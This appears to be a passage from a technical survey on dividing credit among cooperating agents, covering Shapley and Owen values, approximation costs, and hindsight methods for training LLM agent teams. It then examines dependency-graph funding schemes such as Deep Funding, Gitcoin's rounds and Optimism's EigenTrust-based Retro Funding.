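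Jackson criticizes the Myerson value for taking the network as fixed. In his example, player 2 has a link to player 1 and another to player 3, and any linked pair is worth 1. The shares are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. They stay the same even if any of the three could have served equally well in the middle, in which case Jackson considers equal shares more natural. An orchestrator often makes this kind of arbitrary choice when it appoints one of several identical subagents to collect the others' reports. The Myerson value is apt when the links reflect a real limit, such as when only one subagent has access to a private database. Otherwise it gives a subagent extra credit merely for its assigned position in the network.

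### Whether a group could do better alone

A division is in the core if it distributes the full value and gives every group at least what it could earn by itself. The Shapley shares for the fault repair are in the core. L and P together get 0.783 and could earn 0.6 on their own, P and T get 0.633 and could earn 0.3, and P gets 0.517 and could earn 0.2. Many other divisions are also in the core, with L's share anywhere from 0 to 0.6, so the core rules out some divisions but does not determine a single one.

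The Shapley value always lies in the core when a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the group grows, which is true of all three subtasks here. It can fall outside the core when players are substitutes. A standard example is the glove game, which *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) also uses. One player has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and only a matched pair has value, worth 1. The equivalent team of agents could be one patch-writer and two interchangeable test-writers, where a repair needs the patch and one set of tests. The Shapley value gives the patch-writer 2/3 and each test-writer 1/6. But the patch-writer and either test-writer could earn 1 without the other test-writer, and their shares add up to only 5/6. The only division in the core gives the patch-writer everything, because each test-writer would accept less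 than the other to be included.

That division is stable, but it is hard to call it fair to the test-writer whose tests the team used. It also equals the leave-one-out credit. A core division can never give a player more than its leave-one-out credit, because the other players would then get less than they could earn without that player. When either of two subtasks suffices, both have a leave-one-out credit of zero but the full value is 1, so no division lies in the core.

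The core matters when the players can leave. Open-source maintainers can stop working on a project or start a rival version, so a funder has reason to care whether a group of them would do better elsewhere. Subagents that a developer runs can't leave, so credit shares used for training don't need to be in the core.

### The axioms as requirements for training

Shapley's axioms were meant for dividing a payoff, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value they produce as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. A trainer instead uses the shares to set each agent's advantage.

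The null-player axiom carries over best because it gives no credit to a subagent that did nothing, though the result depends on what v measures. Jiang and colleagues tested a workflow whose last agent only merged and formatted the others' work. That agent earned a very small share, but a slight formatting error on its part could collapse the whole score. A share averaged over good runs hides this risk, so the trainer needs credit for each run separately. Harmful formatting would then show up as a negative contribution.

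Symmetry doesn't account for effort, so two subagents that find the same fault get equal credit even if one made two searches and the other forty. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by subtracting the cost of running each agent from the value of the result before computing the shares. The two subagents' contributions then differ, so symmetry no longer requires equal shares.

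Efficiency is open to more serious dispute. A funder needs it, because someone with $900 to distribute can't pay out $1,800. In training, however, an advantage given to one agent takes nothing away from another. Efficiency can also leave nothing to learn from a failed run. If a bad patch makes the repair fail, and every rerun with a piece missing fails too, all the values are zero, so the locator that did its job and the patch-writer that didn't both get a share of zero. Yang and colleagues use Shapley shares only for successful runs, and in failed ones they look for the first error.

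Yang and colleagues defend efficiency by arguing that a fixed total prevents credit from inflating. This matters when one model plays every role. Under leave-one-out credit, the total is 10 for a success that needed all ten of its subtasks, but 1 for a success on a task with a single subtask. The model would therefore learn mainly from tasks with many subtasks. With Shapley shares, the total is 1 in both cases.

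But the usual training calculations undo much of this. SHARP subtracts each agent's own mean reward and divides by that agent's own standard deviation, so the credits no longer add up to the outcome. Feng and colleagues prove a related result for leave-one-out credit. Suppose a team succeeds at a task 90% of the time with a certain agent and 50% of the time without it. The agent's leave-one-out reward is 0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure, with a mean of 0.4, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The plain outcome reward, with its mean of 0.9, gives the same advantages, because subtracting the mean cancels any amount that stays constant across a task's rollouts.

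The cancellation helps Feng and colleagues because they train one model among frozen collaborators and can skip the extra runs without that model. If a whole team were trained this way, every agent would again receive equal credit. Credits can distinguish agents only if they depend on what each agent did in the particular rollout, and efficiency does not ensure that. Efficiency is necessary for dividing money, but in training it is at most a useful way to keep credits on a common scale.

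Additivity has practical advantages. Jiang and colleagues grade answers against a list of weighted criteria, so additivity lets them divide the credit for each criterion separately and add up the shares. A trainer can also average a subagent's shares over a hundred faults to get its share of the average outcome. Critics object that additivity is convenient but has little to do with fairness. In the repair team, halving the leave-one-out credits to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.15 satisfies the other three axioms, and only additivity prevents the use of that kind of rule in general. Many outcome rewards aren't sums anyway. A repair may count only if it works and opens no security hole, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages from two scores don't add up to the advantage from their total.

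But the defenders have a good reply, since the same formula can be derived without additivity. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it follows from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a player's share depends only on its own marginal contributions and never falls when they rise. Rescaled leave-one-out credit violates the last condition. Suppose the test-writer sometimes fixed the fault itself when there was no patch-writer, so that v(T) and v(L, T) were both 0.1 and the rest of the table stayed the same. L would still add the same amount to every group. Its Shapley share would stay at 0.267, but its rescaled leave-one-out share would rise from 0.3 to 0.318, and a trainer using that share would reinforce the locator a little more for something the test-writer did.

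## Reducing the number of reruns needed

Calculating Shapley values requires the value of every possible coalition of subtasks, so a trainer has to run the team for each one. Ten subtasks have 1,024 possible coalitions, and twenty have 1,048,576. Each coalition's value is a success rate, which a single pass-or-fail run estimates poorly. With ten subtasks and one run per coalition, chance alone could put a subtask's share off by about 0.2. Five runs per coalition would reduce that error to 0.1 but require 5,120 runs. At the 131,000 tokens that Zhang records for an average software repair, dividing this one reward would take about 670 million tokens.

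In some games, Shapley values can be calculated without finding the value of every coalition. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied a game in which the players are points on a graph and a group is worth the total weight of the links among its members. Each link's weight is split equally between the two players it joins, so a player's Shapley value is half the total weight of its links. Twenty players therefore need 190 weights instead of about a million coalition values. The paper also showed that exact calculation is #P-hard for weighted voting, where a group wins if its members' votes reach a quota. This means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a large logic puzzle. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2007) found some special voting games where the calculation is easy, and devised a randomized approximation for the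 others.

Agent teams are harder still, because no formula gives v(S) and the trainer has to run the team to find it. Every coalition also has a nonzero weight in the Shapley sum, so the value in any row the trainer skips could change the shares. Computing exact shares from fewer runs therefore requires an assumption about the team. Assuming that only pairs interact, for instance, would miss the 0.2 that L, P and T earn only when all three are present.

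### Sampling orders

The usual approximation averages over some of the orders of joining instead of all of them:

1. Shuffle the subtasks into a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, running the team after each addition.
3. Credit each subtask with the change in the result when it joined.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each subtask's credits.

One order of ten subtasks takes ten runs and gives one estimate for every subtask. *Bounding the Estimation Error* gives the number of orders required, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of random numbers strays from its mean. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), r is the range of a subtask's marginal contributions. To keep the error within ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of orders m must satisfy

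m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If the contributions lie between 0 and 1, estimating a subtask's share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 orders, however many subtasks there are. But when ten subtasks divide 0.9, the average share is only 0.09, and an estimate that may be off by 0.1 can't distinguish it from zero. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes 4,612 orders.

The figure of 185 also depends on the trainer knowing each v(S) exactly. If each run either passes or fails, the result with a subtask minus the result without it can be −1, 0 or 1. This doubles the range to 2 and raises the number of orders needed to 738.

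| Subtasks | Coalitions in the full table | Coalition values in 185 orders | Single runs in 738 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 555 | 2,214 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,850 | 7,380 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,700 | 14,760 |
| 64 | 18 billion billion | 11,840 | 47,232 |

For ten subtasks, 185 orders involve more coalition values than the full table has, so a trainer might as well fill in the table. Sampling starts to reduce the number of reruns at about eleven subtasks. A trainer who wants only one subtask's share can run the team just twice per order, immediately before and after that subtask joins.

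The numbers of orders above give 95% confidence for one share. To cover all the shares at once, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) adds up the chances of a large error in each share. For ten subtasks whose contributions can be negative, this raises the number of orders needed from 738 to 1,199.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread, but the contributions of real subtasks usually vary less. In the repair team, the location subtask (L) adds between 0 and 0.6 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.27. About 29 orders would be enough if the coalition values were known. With one pass-or-fail run per coalition, the randomness of the runs raises the standard deviation to 0.49 and the number of orders needed to 93.

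The proof in *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (2026) separates two sources of error, the noise in each marginal contribution and the limited number of orders. Repeating a run reduces only the noise, while a new order reduces both, so it is better to use each run for a new order. Five runs per coalition would cut L's orders from 93 to 42 but more than double the total number of runs. The guarantee in *MeClear* (2026), which samples orders to value an agent's stored memories, covers only the error from sampling because it takes the measured coalition values as given.

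### Skipping runs and grouping subtasks

A trainer can stop partway through an order if the partial team already does about as well as the full one, and give the remaining subtasks zero credit for that order. When either of two subagents can find the fault, each order ends after the first of them joins. In the repair team, stopping early saves no reruns because the success rate keeps rising until the last subtask joins. But every coalition without a patch is worth zero, so the trainer can fill in half the table without running anything. Each further indispensable subtask halves the number of coalitions left to run.

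However, early stopping can hide the harm an agent does. Jiang and colleagues tested a formatting agent that could spoil an otherwise finished answer. If evaluation of an order stops before the formatter joins, the formatter gets zero credit for that order, even when its true contribution was negative.

The Owen value reduces the number of reruns further by grouping the subtasks. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group join one after another. So when the trainer divides credit within one group, every other group is either wholly present or wholly absent. With twenty subtasks in four groups of five, the trainer needs 976 coalition values instead of 1,048,576.

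The grouping affects the shares, though. If L and P form one group and T stands alone, two of the six orders drop out, namely those in which T joins between L and P. The shares change as follows:

| | L | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.267 | 0.517 | 0.117 |
| Owen value, with L and P grouped | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

T gains because it no longer joins when L or P is still missing and tests add little. The Owen value is a reasonable choice when the groups reflect how the work is organized, such as all the subtasks for one part of a program, but arbitrary groups make the division of credit partly arbitrary too.

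### Reusing saved work

Reruns can start from a saved state partway through the task. The locator's report appears in four of the repair team's eight coalitions, so the trainer can produce it once, save the state and start four runs from there. The 256 continuations for a 64-turn attempt (four per turn) start halfway through on average, so they use about as much compute as 128 full attempts.

Zhang warns that giving a model the same text again doesn't restore its exact internal state, which can add noise to the credit. He recommends running several branches that are meant to be identical and measuring how much their results differ. If removing a subtask changes the result by no more than that amount, the trainer can't use the change to judge the subtask.

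When subtasks don't read each other's output, the trainer can avoid even more reruns by storing all their results. In *CASI* (2026), a credit method for agents that retrieve information, the agent writes its retrieval actions in a single generation and the trainer stores what each action returns. A fixed evaluator then scores every combination of the stored results. For five actions, the evaluator computes 31 scores, and the agent doesn't have to repeat any retrievals.

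These scores are only a rough substitute for reruns. *CASI* compares its credits with Shapley shares computed from actual replays, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of credits have the same proportions. The median similarity was 0.42. Scoring each result by itself reached 0.39 with six scores, so the other 25 scores added little. Leave-one-out credit, also with six scores, did much worse at 0.23.

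Stored results also help little in a chain such as location and patch, because the patch-writer must be rerun whenever the trainer leaves out the location report.

### Predicting the value of a coalition

A model that predicts v(S) can replace the runs altogether. It could be trained on earlier tasks, with a few partial teams run on each. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* proposes predicting the marginal contribution directly. The predictor would learn from Shapley values computed on finished tasks and take as input the new task, an agent's track record and the agents already chosen. An orchestrator could then estimate an agent's contribution before deciding whether to call it.

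*SPRM* (2026) applies a learned value function to the steps of a reasoning chain. If the steps can come in only one order, each step's Shapley share is the value of the chain through that step minus the value of the chain before it. A chain of T steps then needs T + 1 predictions. If the function predicts how the whole attempt will end, its prediction resembles the state value, and an early step such as finding the fault can receive credit.

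Errors in predicted coalition values don't shrink as the trainer samples more orders. *VinePPO* tested the value networks that PPO trains on reasoning tasks and found that they often estimate expected rewards poorly. Predicting coalition values is probably harder, because ordinary training produces examples of complete teams but almost none of teams with pieces missing. A judge model that reads the run can also replace reruns, but it makes its own errors.

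### Shapley shares for pieces of text

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes shares for the parts of a single written answer in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each finished text. The players are tokens, phrases or sentences. To find v(S), the trainer keeps the pieces in S, replaces the others with blank spaces, and has the reward model score the result. The language model doesn't have to write anything again.

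Scoring every combination of N pieces of text would take 2ᴺ calls to the reward model. Cao and colleagues use the Owen value, grouping pieces by the text's structure, so the number of calls grows only with N². Each piece's share becomes a reward at the end of that piece. In one film review, the word "sit" in "disturbing to sit through" received −1.8 and "moving" received +4.0.

The trained models earned higher average rewards on test prompts than models that received the whole reward at the end or an even split across tokens:

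| Task | Model | Reward at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The reward model that provided the training signal also produced these scores, so part of the gain could come from fitting that model's scoring rather than from better output. Separate language models, used as judges, chose SCAR's output over that of ordinary training for 61.2% of summaries and 56.3% of answers. This is a real improvement, but smaller than the rise from 1.60 to 4.35 suggests.

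Using larger pieces greatly reduced computing time. On the summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases, for a similar reward. Cao and colleagues could run each version only once for this comparison.

SCAR needs a reward model that can score incomplete text. A checker that runs a program's tests can't usefully score a patch full of blanks. When SCAR removes a phrase, it also leaves the later text unchanged, even though the model would have written something else without it. SCAR therefore measures how much a phrase adds to the score of a fixed text, not how an action changed what happened next.

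*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps of a mathematical argument as the players. It inserts the steps into alternative chains in different orders and measures what each step adds. Each step gets separate credit, so a correct step can keep its credit in a chain that goes wrong elsewhere. Steps with zero credit are candidates for removal, which shortens the reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, SSVPO beat GRPO, VinePPO and several other methods, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and up to 18.1% fewer tokens. The token savings are in the trained model's output. Computing credit still requires a separate value for each alternative chain.

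Reasoning steps may also make little sense when reordered, as when a line that substitutes x = 4 comes before the line that solves for x. *SPRM* therefore argues that reasoning steps are not interchangeable players and that the symmetry axiom can't apply to them literally. This is less of a problem for subtasks that can run separately, but the repair team would face it too if its patch-writer couldn't start without a location.

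### Credit from hindsight

Some methods avoid reruns by comparing how probable an action was at the time with how probable it is once the outcome is known. Take the agent that fixes a bug 40% of the time, or 70% of the time after opening a certain log file, and assume that it opens the file in 20% of runs. Out of 100 runs, 40 succeed, and 14 of those 40 opened the file. Opening the file is therefore more common among successes (35%) than among all runs (20%). By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two equals the ratio of the success rates:

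P(action | success) / P(action) = Q / V = 0.35 / 0.20 = 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75

The advantage is then V × (ratio − 1) = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, which matches the earlier figure and requires no reruns. In long runs, however, hardly any situation occurs twice, so there are too few repeats to estimate the ratio by counting. Hindsight methods instead show the language model a successful outcome and measure the probability it then assigns to the action.

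Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of reruns needed with HCAPO, a method described in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. After a successful run, the trainer adds the final state to the model's prompt and has the model score each action it took. The trainer divides each score by the run's average, limits the result to a fixed range and multiplies it by the outcome reward. It then normalizes this number and adds it to the GRPO advantage. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text, and the scoring took only 8.3% of the training time.

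With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents also learned to finish WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. But GiGPO, which also needs no reruns, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%, and HCAPO's gains over it are smaller than the variation between training runs.

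Dividing by the run's average is also a questionable shortcut. Bayes' rule compares an action's probability with that same action's earlier probability, whereas HCAPO compares it with the scores of other actions. Suppose a run has two actions, opening a log file and a routine formatting step. When the model is given the outcome, the probability of opening the log file rises from 0.20 to 0.35, while that of the formatting step stays at 0.95. The correct ratios are 1.75 and 1, so opening the log file should get the credit. HCAPO instead divides by the average of 0.65, which gives opening the log file 0.54 and the formatting step 1.46. Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight signals to zero in successful runs, so opening the log file isn't penalized, but it still doesn't get the credit it deserves. And if failed runs earn a reward of zero, the ratio multiplies zero, so HCAPO can't distinguish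 the good steps in a failed run from the bad ones.

*SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on those failures. The trainer shows a successful attempt from the same GRPO group to a copy of the model, called the teacher. For each action or passage of reasoning in a weaker attempt, the trainer compares the teacher's probability with the original model's. In a failed run, it reduces the penalty where the teacher's probability is higher and increases it where the teacher's is lower, but never turns the penalty into a reward.

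On the same two benchmarks and with a model of the same size, SHARPO scored 84.90% on ALFWorld and 75.26% on WebShop, compared with 70.57% and 66.15% for GRPO. These scores are averages of three training runs on 128 test tasks, and the gain on WebShop is large compared with the variation between runs. GRPO's ALFWorld score is seven points lower here than in the HCAPO comparison, so the final scores of SHARPO and HCAPO aren't comparable.

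It is less clear that hindsight produced the gain, because SHARPO also gives more weight to short passages, such as actions, and less to long stretches of reasoning. At the setting that did best on ALFWorld, the teacher's view can change an advantage by 1% for a passage of average length and by 4% at most, while the adjustment for length can change it by 15%. Quadrupling the strength of both left the success rate almost unchanged, at 84.38%. Training with the length adjustment alone would show how much hindsight adds.

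HCAPO and SHARPO both replace the missing counterfactual with an assumption about the model. Du and colleagues prove that the probability gap has the right sign if the teacher's probabilities match the true frequencies of actions among successful runs. A teacher that has seen one successful run may instead favor actions that resemble those in that run. If that run found the fault by running tests, the gap could mark reading the log file as a mistake even though it works just as well. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the agent doesn't normally see prompts containing the outcome, and that small models may judge poorly.

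A model that has seen which file was repaired will expect the locator to name that file, whether the locator found it or guessed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim say that hindsight methods frequently fail to separate skill from luck for reasons like this. Zhang treats such probability ratios as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations or reruns, which seems right. A trainer could check a small sample of runs this way and use hindsight for the rest.

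Yin and colleagues also use no counterfactual. Their search agent summarizes its work as it goes and cites the turns that provided important evidence. The trainer then matches similar searches across the attempts at one question. A cited turn gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed one does, and a larger penalty in the reverse case. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, this beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with a small model and 5.6 with a larger one, or about seven and five questions out of 83. The method assumes that turns contribute independently, which may be acceptable for separate searches but is false for a location and the patch that relies on it.

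None of these hindsight methods produces shares that add up to the outcome, so they can guide training but can't be used to divide a payment. They also require access to the model's probabilities or several attempts at the same task. The table compares the options for one task with 20 subtasks, or with 20 pieces of text or reasoning for methods that work on those instead.

| Method | Extra runs of the team | What is lost |
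|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1,048,576 at one run per coalition | Nothing |
| Sampled orders | Up to 14,760 for one share to within 0.1 | Precision, especially for small shares |
| Early stopping | Fewer, if success levels off before the last subtask | Harm done by subtasks that join late |
| Owen value with four groups of five | 976 at one run per coalition | Independence from the choice of groups |
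| Leave-one-out credit, as in SHARP | 20 | Credit for redundant work, and a fixed total |
| Stored outputs | None, but a score for each combination | The effect of one subtask on another's work |
| Learned v(S) | None after training the predictor | Accuracy where the predictor has seen few examples |
| SCAR | None, but many calls to a reward model | Changes in the text that would have followed |
| SSVPO | A value for each reordered chain | The natural order of the argument |
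| HCAPO and SHARPO | None | A tested counterfactual, and a fixed total |

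## Passing credit along a dependency graph: the open-source funding experiments

Funders can't rerun the development of open-source software, but they can ask people to judge who deserves credit. Hardly anyone could say how much a small library contributed to a whole network of programs. People can more easily estimate how much of the credit for one program belongs to a library it uses directly. Multiplying these shares link by link then gives the library's share of the credit for the whole network.

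### Multiplying shares along a path

A dependency graph is a map of which pieces of work use which others. In the fault repair, the result uses the patch (P) and the tests (T), and the patch uses the location report (L). Suppose a judge gives the patch 0.8 of the credit for the result and the tests 0.2. The judge then considers the patch alone and decides that 0.6 of its credit belongs to the patch-writer's own work and 0.4 to the location. The shares are:

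- P: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- L: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- T: 0.2

The 0.6 is the patch's originality score, the fraction of its credit that it keeps rather than passes to its dependencies. The shares add up to 1 because each step only divides credit that has already arrived.

When several pieces of work use the same input, that input collects credit along every path. If the tests also relied on the location report and passed a tenth of their credit to it, L would get 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34 and T would keep 0.18. In general, let s_j be the share of the result that the judge assigns directly to j, o_i the originality score of i, and w_ij the fraction of i's passed-on credit that goes to j. The credit reaching j is

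r_j = s_j + Σ_i r_i (1 − o_i) w_ij

and j keeps o_j r_j of it.

The number of judgments grows with the number of links. If each of 20 subtasks uses two others, the judge must assign 40 link weights and 20 originality scores, plus the direct shares of the result. Computing the exact Shapley values would require over a million coalition values.

### How Deep Funding fills in the weights

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed Deep Funding in December 2024 as a way to pay projects by this method. Ethereum is a network that records payments and runs programs. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a graph with three layers, with Ethereum at the top, the projects it directly relies on (seed nodes) below it, and their dependencies (child nodes) at the bottom. Each project is a repository, which stores its code online.

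The weights on the links from a project to its dependencies add up to 1, and each seed node also has an originality score. Yeung and colleagues suggest, for example, 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language that avoids depending on other projects, and 0.2 for the Brave browser, a modified copy of Chromium. They also show how the shares multiply, using a graph of the ideas behind Ethereum. The cypherpunk movement passes on 0.6 of its credit, and Swiss direct democracy receives 0.05 of that, or 0.03 of the movement's credit.

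Even local questions become too numerous for people to answer them all. Deep Funding's first challenge had 34 seed nodes and 15,000 weights, according to its website. The organizers therefore ran a data-science contest in which competing models proposed weights for the whole graph. Jurors, who judge the relative worth of contributions, checked a sample. The models closest to the jurors' answers determined the payments.

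A juror compares two repositories and says which is more valuable and by what multiple. The scoring compares that multiple with the ratio of the model's weights, using logarithms so that being wrong by a factor of two costs the same in either direction:

error = log(w_i / w_j) − log(juror's multiple)

Suppose jurors say that A is worth 2 times B, and B is worth 3 times C. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit both answers. If another juror says that A is worth 10 times C, no weights fit all three. Weights of about 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08 then give the smallest sum of squared errors, making A 8.4 times as valuable as C. Yeung and colleagues used squared errors in the contest and a variant called the Huber loss, which reduces the influence of extreme answers, in the market that followed.

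### From a contest to a prediction market

The contest had two weaknesses. A model builder could enter many models and collect a prize for whichever happened to do well. Entrants also had to supply a weight for every link, including links they knew nothing about. Yeung and colleagues proposed a prediction market instead, in which people bet money on what jurors would say.

In the market for seed nodes, each repository has a token that pays out the weight jurors eventually give it. If a token costs 3 cents and the jurors settle on a weight of 0.05, it pays 5 cents. Traders who think a repository is undervalued buy its token, which raises the price. The prices serve as the weights. A builder gains nothing by submitting the same prediction under several names, and a trader can bet on only a few familiar projects.

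Traders bet on each project's originality in a separate market, using two tokens, UP and DOWN. If jurors give a project a score of 0.8, its UP token pays 80 cents and its DOWN token pays 20. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a project that buys its own UP token until the price reaches a dollar, to keep all its funding. If jurors later score the project 0.8, it loses up to 20 cents per token, and the traders who bought DOWN tokens profit.

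Jurors don't have to evaluate every project. For $1, a trader can buy a stake in every project's originality score, and that dollar is split equally among the stakes in the projects that jurors evaluate. If jurors evaluate ten projects, each of those stakes is worth 10 cents and the others are worth nothing. Traders don't know which projects jurors will choose, so they have a reason to price all of them carefully.

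Yeung and colleagues also argue that the market can be more accurate than the jurors who settle it. A small jury's answer is the true weight plus some shared bias and some random error. Traders can't predict the random error, so they bet on the average answer. If they also don't know the jurors' shared bias, they do best by betting on the true weight.

The argument about random error is sound, but traders can learn much about bias from past judgments, many of which are public. They earn money by predicting jurors, so they profit from including any bias they find in their predictions. Model builders do much the same. In Gitcoin's *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contest entrant describes gradually concentrating the weights on fewer repositories because each step improved the score, until Solidity alone had about 37% of the total. In *Deep Funding Level III*, Anas relied most on the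 weights that the jurors' app had already filled in, assuming that most jurors would change only a few.

In *Deep Funding*, a set of notes by a model builder, Gasquez raises the more basic objection that nobody can measure how good the weights are once they are set, and that the project has no falsifiable test of whether it beats other ways of giving out money. He also asks why the organizers don't pay projects directly from the jurors' comparisons, without a market. A market could be worthwhile for the thousands of links that no juror looks at, but where jurors have already compared all the projects, it mainly forecasts answers that the organizers could use directly.

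### What the trial run cost

Gitcoin, an organization that runs grant rounds for open-source software, reports a trial of both versions in late 2025. Jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 repositories. According to Gitcoin's timeline, the Ethereum Foundation provided $25,000 for the contest, which drew 30 entries. The organizers used the winner's predictions to divide funds among the repositories.

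Traders staked more than $10,000 in the market. The organizers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five of them made a profit and three made a minor loss. The organizers also supplied about $44,000 in liquidity so that traders could always buy and sell, and got back about $38,000. Gitcoin treats the difference of about $6,000 as the cost of obtaining information, which comes to about $133 per repository.

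This view of the cost makes sense only if trading moved prices closer to the jurors' weights. Gitcoin assumes that it did. The loss is some evidence for this, because an automated market of this kind generally loses money to traders who move prices toward the final result and gains money from those who move them away. Comparing the starting and final prices directly with the jurors' weights would provide better evidence. The traders' profits also came partly from the organizers' $6,000, so they don't show that such a market could pay for itself.

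In an earlier experiment without jurors, 11 models predicted how a grant round would divide $1.5 million among projects, according to Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. The best model had an error of 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for random guessing. Models can therefore predict how a funding process will divide money, whether or not the division reflects what each project contributed.

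### The $350,000 round

Gitcoin then assigned $350,000 to a full Deep Funding round for Ethereum's developer tools and infrastructure. The organizers carried over 44 repositories from the trial and collected 201 new candidates from applications and expert suggestions. They used the trial's winning model to pick the top 80 candidates, then removed those with no recent activity and those labeled as apps in their own descriptions, which left 53. With the 44 from the trial and Deep Funding's own repository, the round had 98 repositories.

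The same model set the starting prices in the market for seed nodes, so it influenced both which projects took part and how much each would receive if nobody traded.

Three markets determine a payment. Gitcoin's worked example uses go-ethereum, a program for running part of the Ethereum network:

| Step | Judged value | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Seed node's share of the pool | 0.1 of $350,000 | $35,000 |
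| Kept by go-ethereum | originality of 0.8 | $28,000 |
| Shared among its dependencies | the remaining 0.2 | $7,000 |

A dependency with a weight of 0.05 would receive $350 from this project, plus whatever reached it through other seed nodes. The real amounts were probably smaller. When Gitcoin published its update, go-ethereum had a weight of 3.1%, behind only Foundry, a toolkit for developers, at 3.3%. With a weight of 3.1% and the same originality, go-ethereum would receive $10,850 and pass on $2,170.

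The dependency weights needed the most preparation. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg explains that the raw data contained 13,099 links from the 98 repositories, many of them to packages that a project didn't use directly. An AI agent searched each project's code and removed such links, leaving 5,314. The agent then wrote a report on how the project used each remaining dependency. A language model compared random pairs of a project's dependencies, choosing the more important one in each pair and estimating how many times more important it was. The number of pairs was about five times the number of dependencies. The model considered how much of the project a dependency supported, what would break without it, how hard it would be to replace, how much work it had saved and how much of the relevant function it performed. A fitting program turned the comparisons into weights that added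 up to 1.

These weights became the market's starting prices, and Niemerg also showed them to the repositories' maintainers, who could correct any they disagreed with. Maintainers typically changed four to seven entries in lists of up to 70. One argued for more weight on a dependency because of planned work that the model had no information about. Filling in the weights beforehand saves a lot of effort, but the market and the people who settle it then start from the same model's estimates, so any agreement between them is partly a result of that shared starting point.

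By the time of Gitcoin's update, only about 50 evaluators had contributed to the weights. They had supplied roughly 500 judgments, including 200 comparisons of seed nodes (out of 4,753 possible pairs) and 50 judgments of originality. Traders had bet only $1,500 to influence how $350,000 would be divided. With so little trading, the starting prices could determine much of the final division.

A committee of three people, one of them an operator of the round, chooses which jurors' judgments count, based on the strength of the reasons behind them. According to Gitcoin's page for the round, an evaluator's judgment may also override the market if the organizers suspect manipulation or see large price swings. These precautions are sensible, but they return some control to a small committee, which the mechanism was meant to avoid.

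Gitcoin planned to settle the markets, publish the evaluations and set the payments at the end of its next grant round, GG25. One contest entry, the *Ethereum Dependency Importance Model* (2026), is dated May 2026, so model builders were still working on the contest then. There appears to be no public report of the final settlement or of any payments from the $350,000. The round is therefore evidence that people can build such a system, but not yet of how well it divides money.

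### Optimism's use of EigenTrust

Optimism, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum, used a dependency graph in a different way and did pay out money. Its Retro Funding program rewards work that has already proved useful. In Season 7, which covered February to July 2025, it paid the makers of developer tools every month. Cervone records a budget of 8 million OP, Optimism's token.

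In this program, an algorithm rather than a juror sets the individual weights, deriving them from public records, as Open Source Observer's *S7* explains. The graph's nodes are blockchain projects, developers and developer tools. A blockchain project has a link to each tool whose packages it uses and to each developer who contributed code to it. A developer has a link to each tool they worked on or engaged with on GitHub.

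Each node gets a starting weight, which the program calls pretrust. For a blockchain project, this depends on its transactions, fees and users over 180 days. For a tool, it depends on published packages and on GitHub stars and forks (bookmarks and copies by other users). A developer's starting weight comes from the projects he or she contributed to. The algorithm, EigenTrust, then spreads these weights along the links until the scores stop changing:

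t = αp + (1 − α)Cᵀt

Here t is the list of final scores and p is the list of starting weights. C contains the link weights, scaled so that each node's outgoing weights add up to 1, and Cᵀt gives the total score each node receives from the others. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the starting weights count compared with the links.

For example, suppose a lending app has a starting weight of 0.3 and uses only a compiler, while a game has a starting weight of 0.2 and uses the compiler and a debugger equally. The compiler starts at 0.2 and the debugger, which has more GitHub stars, starts at 0.3. The compiler's score is proportional to 0.2 + (1 − α)(0.3 + 0.1), and the debugger's to 0.3 + (1 − α)(0.1).

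| α | Compiler's share of the money | Debugger's share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 53% |

The compiler earns more when α is low because the apps rely on it, but the debugger earns more when α is high because it is popular on GitHub.

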